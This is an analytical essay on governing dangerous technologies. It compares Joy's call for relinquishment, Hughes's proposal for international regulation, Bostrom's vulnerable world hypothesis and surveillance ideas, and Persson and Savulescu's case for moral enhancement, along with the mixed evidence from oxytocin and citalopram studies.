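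Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for warning in 2006 that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. He considered this a slide from "not certainly impossible" to "worth preparing for". Few people who follow the field in 2026 would still call human-level AI by 2050 implausible.

The speculators' two good guesses do not vindicate speculation in general, since gray goo was also a guess, but they do suggest that a sensible person's disbelief is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario. The philosopher of technology Grunwald took a more useful middle position. He argued that speculation has a place if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not treat it as applied ethics. Nordmann held a similar view, since he accepted far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation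 can raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. The argument has since moved to AI, where Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, warn against "speculative dogmatism".

A sensible compromise is to put more effort into addressing a risk as the evidence for it grows. Freitas's calculation was worth doing even if replicators were very unlikely, because it needed little more than published data and one person's time. Justifying a worldwide network of defensive nanorobots would have required much better evidence that somebody could build the replicators it was meant to stop.

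### How much foresight is enough

Finishing all safety work before enhancement begins would require complete foresight, which Collingridge's dilemma rules out. Giving safety absolute priority would also require estimating probabilities far more precisely than anyone can.

Keeping safety work in pace with development requires only limited foresight. Regulators need to recognise the kinds of technology whose mistakes they could not undo. They can ask whether a technology can copy itself or spread, whether it affects people who never chose to use it, whether anyone can recall it, and whether the damage would show before it was too late. For a removable implant, the answers are mostly reassuring, so supervised trial and error is enough. For a free-roaming replicator, nearly all the answers are worrying, which justifies requiring safeguards before anyone builds one, even if the year and the odds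 are unknown. Hughes's demand that regulation should exist before the threat does is reasonable in this form, and so is testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before release.

These questions would have helped even with CFCs. Nobody in 1928 could have predicted the damage to the ozone layer, but the chemists knew that the gas was very stable, which was why they wanted it, and that no one could collect it once it leaked. That was a good reason to find out where the gas went, which nobody did until James Lovelock began measuring it in the air around 1970. It would not have justified a ban, because the refrigerants that CFCs replaced were killing people in their kitchens.

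## Controlling dangerous technologies without giving them up

The computer scientist Bill Joy thought that a few technologies justified a ban and that people should give them up before anyone finished inventing them. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped create the Java programming language, so critics could not easily attribute his warning to ignorance or a dislike of machines. Hughes later accepted most of Joy's account of the danger but argued for letting the technologies develop under an international regulator with the power to inspect laboratories and punish governments.

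### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried chiefly about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can go on multiplying after its maker has lost control of it.

Far more people would also have access to these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials, secret information and large plants. Joy expected that knowledge alone would eventually be enough to cause mass destruction, and knowledge is easy to copy. Companies competing for profit were doing most of the work, so no government could confine it to a few secret laboratories.

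Joy did not expect defences to solve the problem. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He concluded that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He did not oppose genetic engineering as such, and thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers were careful.

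Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Such weapons took enormous effort to develop but were easy to copy, so the United States was safer not developing them. He admitted that policing a similar decision for commercial technology would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

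Self-replication is not a very good test of danger. The engineered bacteria that make insulin copy themselves in steel tanks without threatening anyone, while a weapon that cannot copy itself could still ruin a civilisation if enough people could make one at home. Joy's point about access is more general and has held up better than his timetable for nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers was quite likely to come within 20 years, but it did not.

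The ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, asked for a broader but less permanent restriction. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reported that it wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until people had investigated every safety issue and dealt with the social effects. This would have covered ordinary nanoparticles as well as hypothetical replicators. A moratorium can end in principle, but nobody could have met the condition for ending this one. A rule against selling a particular kind of particle before testing its toxicity would have been much easier to defend.

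### Hughes's reply

Hughes began by agreeing that the threats were real. Scientists had already published the genetic sequences of influenza, plague and anthrax, and Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a lethal strain of mousepox. He thought even a small chance of a catastrophe on this scale called for dramatic action.

But he did not think a ban would work. Dual-use technologies serve both beneficial and destructive purposes, and governments had never agreed to give one up completely. They wanted nuclear power, vaccines and industrial chemicals, and would want the products of nanotechnology and genetic engineering too. A ban would also stop law-abiding countries from preparing defences against those that cheated. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Nobody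 can develop a vaccine against a weaponised disease without working on the disease, and giving up the technology would leave people less able to deal with natural epidemics.

Joy could have answered part of this by pointing out that the convention he admired prohibits biological weapons but permits vaccine research, so giving up a weapon does not have to mean giving up the science behind it. Defensive research also creates risks. Hughes mentioned the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, as a reason for the growth of American biodefence, but the FBI later concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had posted them.

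Other critics of Joy preferred self-regulation. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, considered the new technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Hughes welcomed professional codes and national export controls as ways to gain time, but thought them inadequate for a catastrophic threat, because voluntary codes bind only the people who accept them and national laws apply only within a country's borders. He concluded that the world needed binding international rules, with agencies able to verify and enforce them. These agencies had to exist before the threats did, whereas governments usually regulate dangerous cars and toxic chemicals after people have been hurt.

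Hughes dismissed bans partly because governments would never adopt them, but the same objection applies to his own plan for powerful international agencies, which he admitted might sound as quixotic as giving up the technologies. Countries would have less reason to refuse his plan than a ban, because they could keep the benefits of the technologies. But his plan would be harder to enforce. As Joy pointed out, verification becomes more difficult as forbidden activities become harder to tell apart from legitimate ones. If nobody were allowed to own a DNA synthesiser, finding one would prove a violation, whereas if thousands of laboratories had licences, an inspector would have to know what each machine was making.

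### The regulatory system

Inspection would be the core of the system. Hughes wanted international agencies to check whether governments enforced the rules and to inspect private and military laboratories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspected nuclear plants, but he thought the new technologies would require more intrusive checks, because dangerous biological work can be done in a small building and AI research doesn't require a particular kind of building. He conceded that people could deceive the inspectors in any such system.

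Automated monitoring would help detect dangers that inspectors missed. Hughes's examples were the satellites Freitas proposed for detecting the heat of runaway nanomachines, the World Health Organization's network for identifying new epidemics, and the groups that track computer viruses. All of these detect a danger only after its release, so they can only limit the damage.

Laboratories would have to keep records, account for their specimens, and train and vet their staff. Hughes took his most specific proposal from the Harvard biologist George Church. Manufacturers would fit every DNA synthesiser with an electronic locator and program it to block dangerous sequences. They would sell the machines only to approved laboratories, which would register them with an international authority.

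Some research would also go through a security review before publication. Even Kurzweil and Joy had agreed in 2005 that putting the 1918 influenza virus's genome online was a mistake. Hughes cited an American advisory board as a start, but it covered only federally funded work, and he wanted international rules for private and academic researchers too. The board's later experience shows how hard such review is. In December 2011 it asked two teams to withhold details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but it reversed its advice three months later, and journals published both papers in full.

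A government that broke the rules would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Hughes pointed out that countries already accept trade sanctions if they fail to protect foreign patents and copyrights. It would be odd to enforce film copyrights more strictly than a rule against engineered plagues, though governments and companies profit more directly from protecting copyrights.

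Hughes also thought that governments should pay for defensive research, because private firms would not invest enough in preventing a disaster that might never happen. The record since then supports him. BARDA, an American biodefence agency that he described shortly before it was created, helped to pay in 2020 for COVID-19 vaccines that reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery. But public funding depends on politics, and in August 2025 the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public first.

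He also wanted engineers to build safety into the technology, for example by making nanomachines that need a special material to reproduce. Another of his examples was the sterile seed that Monsanto had considered selling, which would have prevented engineered crops from spreading their genes. But farmers could not have saved such seed for the following year, which would have made them more dependent on the company. A technoprogressive has to weigh that dependence against the safety benefit.

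Finally, industries that profit from risky technologies would pay a special tax to fund safety research. Hughes contrasted this with Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites, which he thought taxpayers had been left to pay for. In fact, a tax on oil and chemical companies paid for much of Superfund until the end of 1995, when Congress let the tax expire. Congress restored it only in the 2020s. The example therefore supports his proposal, but it also shows how easily an industry can escape such a tax.

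### Why detection depends on open societies

Hughes accepted that so much inspection and secrecy would involve trade-offs between safety and freedom, but argued that threats cannot be found without open societies. He thought the worst dangers came from secret military programmes and from groups hiding inside closed regimes. In a democracy, trade unions, campaigners and journalists can investigate a suspicious illness or a leaking factory, and independent advisers can contradict the government.

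In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Soviet citizens had no free press or independent doctors' organisation through which to challenge the story.

Openness is not enough, though. Japan had the free citizens Hughes wanted, and when the sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. The authorities did not act on the complaints or work out what the sect was doing, and two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's underground.

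His limits on publication also conflict with openness, unless the public can know who is doing dangerous research and under what safeguards without learning how to do it. Regulators could probably keep the two kinds of information separate in most cases, but this is harder when outside scientists need the technical details to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### What the arms-control record supports

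Hughes based much of his case on the history of arms control, especially the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention. He thought that only agencies like the IAEA had made any progress, "and that slight". His account needs several corrections, some of which support his argument.

Weapons inspections in Iraq both failed and succeeded. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared, and it missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. It then gained wider powers there and, through a voluntary agreement from 1997, in many other countries. Hughes cited the war of 2003 as a result of the United Nations' inability to make Iraq cooperate, but inspectors were back in the country by then, and on 7 March they reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq had not revived the programme, but the United States and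 its allies invaded despite the report.

Inspection has worked less well where a government was determined to resist it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the inspectors for good in 2009. Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring in 2015, but the United States left that agreement three years later and Iran began enriching uranium to much higher levels. Military force is the last resort in Hughes's plan, but after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

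Agreements between the largest nuclear powers have also weakened. Hughes was right that the United States and Russia never allowed inspections "anytime, anywhere", although their 1991 treaty permitted short-notice visits to declared sites. Inspections under a later treaty, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it remained a party to the convention. Hughes wrote incorrectly that it had withdrawn. He also wrote that Nixon had dismantled the American chemical weapons programme, but Nixon had ended the biological one, as Joy said. The convention still has no inspectorate, and a working group that its members set up in 2022 was still arguing about verification three years later.

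The best evidence for Hughes's position is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he barely used. In force since 1997, it bans chemical weapons, lets countries keep their chemical industries, and provides for inspections of civilian plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so the treaty did not stop a government that was willing to lie. But it dealt with a dual-use technology in roughly the way Hughes recommended.

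Critics give such agreements less credit. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quoted a scholar who called non-proliferation "more dream than practical program". That is too harsh for nuclear weapons, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them now. Thierer's better point was that nobody can tell how much of this success came from treaties and how much from the enormous cost of making a bomb. The threats that worried Hughes are closer to biological weapons, where arms control has been weakest, because an engineered virus would need no uranium or large plant.

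### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. The order of invention can matter a great deal, even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. The concept dates from 2002, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a fuller account of its limits.

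Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over the ten-year gap is nearly 10 per cent. Delaying the technology by three years and bringing the defence forward by four would shrink the gap to three years and the risk to about 3 per cent, without anyone permanently giving up a technology.

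Favoring protective technologies requires less agreement than a ban. In *Against Relinquishment*, an essay on the IEET's website, Cortese (2013) argued that relinquishment is never global, so a country that bans a technology moves the work to places with less oversight, some of them undemocratic. A research funder who favors protective technology can do some good without a treaty. Bostrom suggested spending more on monitoring disease outbreaks and nothing on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would make bombs easier to build.

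The approach still depends on recognising dangerous technologies early, but researchers can create a hazard while looking for something useful, as the mousepox accident shows. Refusing to fund dangerous work may also achieve little if someone else pays for it. If attack remains easier than defence however far both advance, changing the order in which they are developed only delays the danger.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

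Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could not warn colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would soon discover it for themselves. Governments could not collect all the glass and metal in the world. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but in a population of several billion that would still be many people. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considered this luck, since nobody had chosen the laws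 of physics for their safety.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

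| How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Nuclear bombs from household materials | Extremely reliable policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain from using a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An authority that can restrain states |
| Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global agreement and ordinary law enforcement |
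| A technology has a hidden catastrophic effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

For the first of these dangers, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived, and human officers would investigate anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argued that governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days while the system would take years to set up.

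Bostrom argued that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis was false, but he did not claim that it was true. He called his argument one reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, but deliberately left the overall judgement open and did not say that the world should build the Panopticon.

Surveillance might not be enough even if people accepted it. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction if they could, and that the system stops 99.9 per cent of them. Eight would still succeed. If each destroyed a city, civilisation would probably survive, and the system would have prevented almost 8,000 such attacks. But the system would have failed if each could release a virus that killed everyone. The Panopticon is therefore most useful against weapons of intermediate power, and it would have to be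 practically perfect to protect against the most destructive ones.

### Would a world authority be workable or safe?

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) doubted that countries would ever agree to such controls, because they do not face the same risks. He wrote that people in the coldest parts of Siberia have little reason to pay taxes to prevent warming, and that countries with much to gain from AI or nanotechnology will not give up control over these technologies. He also thought that scientists could ignore voluntary codes, and that small groups could run dangerous experiments cheaply and out of sight.

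The agreement on CFCs shows that countries can cooperate despite different interests. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members change their equipment. Every country eventually joined. But few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available and the chemicals had little military value, so Lerner is probably right about technologies that could win a war. His point about hidden experiments also applies to control by nation-states, which he prefers, since a group that can hide from international inspectors can probably hide from national ones.

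Thierer, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called global regulatory control of AI "both unwise and unlikely to work", and extended the criticism to the surveillance Bostrom described. He argued that no international body could persuade every government to let it watch all their scientists, and that the fear of losing trade secrets would discourage protective as well as dangerous research. He preferred constant communication between governments, professional standards and other informal rules. Hughes also wanted these, as a first step. They may work well for companies that care about their reputation, but would not stop a sect that wants to kill people.

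The objection about tyranny is harder to answer. Lerner argued that a global ruler with modern technology and a mission to save humanity would be more dangerous than separate nations. Cortese added that if a world government became corrupt, no outside power could correct it. Bostrom acknowledged this danger and suggested designing surveillance so that several independent bodies would have to approve each use. No one knows whether a determined government could get around such a safeguard. The Panopticon makes sense only if it prevents more existential risk than it creates, and nobody can estimate either amount with much confidence.

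Technoprogressives can also object that Bostrom's argument would in theory be satisfied if one superpower became strong enough to impose controls on everyone else in an emergency. This would stabilise the world without giving most people any say, which is incompatible with Carrico's demand for legitimate and accountable authorities. Hughes's agencies would at least rest on treaties, but he explained much more about how they would supervise governments than about how citizens would supervise them.

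An international regulator does not have to be a world government, however. The IAEA cannot tax anyone, command an army or make laws on other subjects, and separate agencies with narrow powers would be much harder to turn into a dictatorship. They would also be easier to defy, as North Korea has shown.

### Answers that do not require mass surveillance

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gave up too quickly on finding the black balls in advance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposed a map of possible technologies showing which ones depend on which others and where the dangers are. He compared this to how a good car mechanic knows which parts are likely to fail without understanding every part in detail. Such a map would help funders decide what to delay, but it would also show terrorists where to look, so its makers would face the same problem as Bostrom's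 imaginary physicist.

Ćirković also wanted to reduce the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He suspected that totalitarian governments and ideologies produce many of them. His main example came from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who has suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo developed in a democracy, although the sect itself was fairly totalitarian. Even if he was wrong, there are many other reasons to oppose totalitarianism.

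Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one such person, a thousand or a million. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, there is only about a one in twenty chance that the number required is between half the present total and the full total, which is the only case where halving helps.

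Bostrom's more modest suggestions look better than his Panopticon. They include background checks in some biological laboratories, tighter rules about who can buy certain equipment, protection for whistleblowers, and better air filters. He also suggested having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that most laboratories would not need their own synthesisers. This is close to Church's proposal, which Hughes had endorsed twelve years earlier. Many DNA suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily, and a legal requirement would cover the others. Governments could enforce it without watching anyone at home, and could repeal it if it proved useless.

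Such controls work only while a dangerous project needs something scarce, like a machine, a sample or a skilled colleague. If that changed, air filters and vaccines would still help, but they do not protect against every weapon. If a technology ever let one person destroy a city with household materials, narrow rules would not be enough, and a democratic government would have to decide how much of its citizens' privacy to give up for protection that might still fail.

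## Enhancement as a way of reducing risk

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed changing the people who would misuse dangerous technology, instead of keeping it from them through licences, inspections and surveillance. They think evolution prepared human beings for life in small groups with simple tools and left them morally unfit to handle weapons that could end life on Earth. If they are right, some enhancement has to come before humanity can control its risks, which reverses the order that Bostrom and most technoprogressives recommend.

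### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention or reasoning, for example with drugs, implants or genetic changes. Moral enhancement is a change that will probably leave a person with morally better motives than before, as Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defined it. Persson and Savulescu compared the two in a 2008 article. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quoted their summary, which has five steps:

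1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single people to harm millions.
3. In a population of billions, some people will want to do so, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
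5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

They saw a reason to oppose cognitive enhancement for the foreseeable future, though they did not claim that science was bad overall. They wanted any research on cognitive enhancement to go together with research on moral enhancement, and thought there would be strong reasons to make moral enhancements obligatory if safe ones ever appeared.

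Harris called the first step "totally implausible". In December 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. He probably saved nine times as many lives as the gunman in Persson and Savulescu's main example had taken. Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that rescuers need an emergency, while any driver can plough into a crowd on any day. A life also depends on countless conditions, so removing one is enough to end it, but preserving one is only a small part of keeping someone alive.

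Harris is right about the historical record, since vaccines have saved far more people than terrorists have killed. The argument can still hold, because it depends only on the narrower claim that some harms are final. Persson and Savulescu call the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth "Ultimate Harm". No benefit can match it, because someone who saves the world today cannot guarantee that it will still exist next year.

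The third step is harder to defend as a case for moral enhancement. Suppose again that about 8,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could. If nine-tenths of humanity took a perfect moral enhancer, and would-be destroyers took it as readily as everyone else, 800 of them would remain. Under Bostrom's rough assumption about how many such people a future weapon might require, this reduction would have only about a one in six chance of preventing civilisation's destruction.

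The people with the worst motives would be the last to volunteer, which helps explain the case for compulsion. But making eight billion people take a treatment would require about as much policing as the surveillance it was supposed to replace. Harris also pointed out that carelessness and stupidity can cause disasters. Persson and Savulescu accepted this and said that moral enhancement was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

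### Climate change and the limits of democracy

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the Future*, extended the argument from a malicious few to the decent majority. Their article *Moral Enhancement*, drawn from the book, describes how people care mainly about the near future and a small circle of family and friends, and feel little responsibility for harm they cause together with millions of others. These habits of mind worked well enough in groups of up to 150, but they work badly for climate change, where each person's contribution is too small to notice and most of the victims are far away or not yet born.

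Savulescu and Persson doubted that democracy could make up for this. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which shows that a large group of voters can be much more reliable than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a bias towards the present lowers that chance to 49 per cent, the majority will be wrong just as often.

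This is a serious challenge to technoprogressives, who want democratic bodies to control technological risk. But nobody has measured whether the right figure is 49 or 51, and it can change as voters learn. Britain roughly halved its own greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2023, under governments that voters could dismiss. Cheaper technology helped by reducing the sacrifice that climate policy required. Global emissions still rose over the same period, so Savulescu and Persson could fairly answer that the response has been too slow. Even so, technology and laws achieved part of what they hoped to achieve by improving people's motives.

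### The objection from science

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, a reply to the 2008 article, Elizabeth Fenton argued that moral enhancement would itself require major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might speed up. Slowing cognitive enhancement for safety would therefore also delay moral enhancement, the proposed remedy.

Fenton also thought Persson and Savulescu underestimated the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which only someone "almost crazy" would enter. Fenton answered that the gain is not small for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Refusing to enter is also dangerous if, for example, better scientists could find a way to limit climate change.

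Persson and Savulescu largely accepted the point about delay. In 2011 they wrote that pausing cognitive enhancement "would hardly be coherent", since the search for moral enhancement might depend on it. They wanted to pursue both kinds of research at once. This makes their position more sensible but a much weaker reason for caution, because the dangerous research would go ahead whether or not the moral research succeeded.

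Cognitive and moral enhancement may be impossible to pursue separately. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argued in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) that the two aims cannot be cleanly separated. Someone who reasons better about the consequences of an action has improved cognitively and, in part, morally.

### The objection from freedom

Harris began his objection about freedom with Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He called the gap between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". If a drug closed that gap, people would behave well because they had to, and Harris saw no virtue in that. He preferred education and cognitive enhancement, which help people see what is right but leave the choice to them.

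Persson and Savulescu replied that a drug that makes people do what they think right more often would leave them free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, they can be free when the drug is one of those causes. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, the drug can only influence people, who remain free to resist it. They added that a thoroughly honest person also finds it psychologically impossible to cheat a friend, but is not considered a robot for that reason.

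This is a good answer to the worry that very good people are not free, but it does not justify compulsion. A man who takes a pill to control his temper acts for his own reasons, while a prisoner whose guards put the same pill in his food does not, even if both men end up equally gentle.

The two sides later argued about a "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) thought that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom they lost. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) questioned whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing to try to be good. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection, in *Better living through chemistry*, was more political. He argued that such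 a machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened, because somebody would hold power over them. He also expected that governments or others would mostly misuse real techniques for shaping behaviour.

Of the objections, Sparrow's should trouble technoprogressives most. They can accept compulsory rules, such as speed limits, because citizens can vote to repeal them. But a government that could alter its citizens' motives might also alter their wish to vote against it.

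### What the drugs have done so far

All this assumes that moral enhancers are possible. The hormone oxytocin became the best-known candidate in 2005, when researchers in Zurich reported that a nasal spray made people more trusting. In their game, an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. The 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent 17 per cent more on average than the 29 who had inhaled a placebo.

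Later results were much weaker. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce a dramatic finding that oxytocin made people less careful about sealing an envelope containing their secrets. The samples were large enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022) reports that six studies had failed to replicate the trust result by 2015. In another famous experiment, 30 people judged emotions from photographs of eyes and got about 27 out of 36 right after oxytocin, compared with 26 after a placebo. Attempts to repeat it had mixed results, and in one, people did worse on oxytocin.

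The Zurich study's senior author then helped run a much larger test. According to the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?*, the researchers tested 677 men, some of whom never met and some of whom first talked in small groups. Oxytocin had no general effect on trust. The researchers found a possible effect among men who were not very trusting to begin with and had not met the others, but only by searching the data afterwards.

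In 2026 a team that included some of the same researchers tested that possibility directly in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues). They stated their hypothesis in advance and recruited 359 such men, who played anonymously. Those given oxytocin showed about 15 per cent more trust. This is much better evidence than the 2005 result, but it supports a much narrower claim.

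The claim also concerns trust, not altruism or justice, which Persson and Savulescu consider the core moral dispositions. Trust would help with problems like climate change, because people are more willing to make sacrifices when they expect others to do the same. It would do little to stop a terrorist and might make the terrorist's acquaintances easier to deceive.

Antidepressants that raise serotonin activity have had fewer tests. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of one such drug, citalopram, made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several and more willing to accept unfair offers of money. Whether either change is an improvement depends on one's moral theory, and someone who accepts unfairness may have a weaker sense of justice.

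In a 2015 study of about 90 people, the benefit was clearer. People on a placebo gave up about 44 pence for each electric shock they spared a stranger and 35 pence for each one they spared themselves. People on citalopram gave up 73 and 60 pence, respectively. The drug made people more averse to causing pain, but it did not make them care more about strangers relative to themselves.

Other methods have similar problems. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation can change particular capacities but not moral behaviour as a whole, and that greater empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders. Stronger moral motivation could also be dangerous in someone with terrible beliefs. In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres argued that moral enhancement could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous and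 others less so. For example, a person who thinks that ending all life would end suffering might become more determined if a drug made suffering harder to bear.

Persson and Savulescu never claimed to have a working enhancer, and wrote that the research might take too long. Nearly two decades later, that concern still looks right. A few small effects in laboratories justify continuing the research, but not relying on enhancement for protection against biological weapons.

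### The "safest unsafe passage"

A different argument for putting enhancement early relies on better thinking, and does not assume that technology will turn out well. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, published it in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Verdoux was a pen name of Émile Torres, who at that time still defended transhumanism. The argument has two premises:

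- Pursuing transhumanism would make it more likely that humanity destroys itself.
- The alternatives would raise that likelihood even more.

People who want to survive should therefore choose transhumanism, the "safest unsafe passage" into the future.

To support the first premise, Verdoux counted 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's catalogue, compared with one or two before 1945. Verdoux also cited estimates of a 30 per cent chance of extinction within 500 years (Leslie), at least 25 per cent within a century (Bostrom) and 50 per cent by 2100 (Rees). Verdoux inferred from these figures that existential risk is rising, and that the trend might end in an "existential risk singularity", in which new dangers appear too fast for anyone to cope.

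The figures are not enough to establish this. The number of categories depends on how finely one divides them. The three estimates were guesses published within about eight years of one another, so they cannot show a trend, and Leslie's is equivalent to only about 7 per cent a century. It is still reasonable to think that the danger has grown since 1945, when nuclear weapons appeared. The second premise is more important, and Verdoux defended it by ruling out three alternatives.

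| Alternative | What people would give up | Verdoux's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Broad relinquishment | Whole fields, such as genetic engineering or nanotechnology | Amateurs would continue in secret, and no country would stop unless the others did |
| "Steady as she goes" | Modifying human beings, but not other technology | Dangerous tools would remain, and human modification would go underground |
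| Anarcho-primitivism | Almost everything since the invention of farming | The transition would cause suffering on an enormous scale |

Verdoux also saw a positive reason to choose transhumanism. People with better memories and reasoning might understand and control dangers that no one alive today can. Harris shares this hope, but Persson and Savulescu warn that the same improvements would help attackers.

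Torres (2009) was more cautious in *Rational Capitulationism*, a shorter essay published under the author's own name. Torres called the conclusion tentative and reached it "by a process of elimination". Torres also admitted that the essay concentrated on the problems that technology creates, and that defences might grow as fast as the dangers.

An argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete. Neither piece properly considers an international regulator like the one Hughes had proposed two years earlier, and Verdoux mentioned differential technological development only briefly, as a partial protection against foreseeable risks. Both options allow transhumanist technology while trying to control its dangers, which is a more careful approach than Verdoux's argument requires.

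### Can technological advance be stopped?

The case against relinquishment depends on the belief that technological advance cannot be stopped. Verdoux quoted the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared a ban on genetic engineering to the American prohibition of alcohol. Prohibition failed partly because the knowledge and equipment for brewing were widely available. But economists have estimated that it reduced drinking to about 30 per cent of its previous level at first, and that drinking then recovered to only 60 or 70 per cent.

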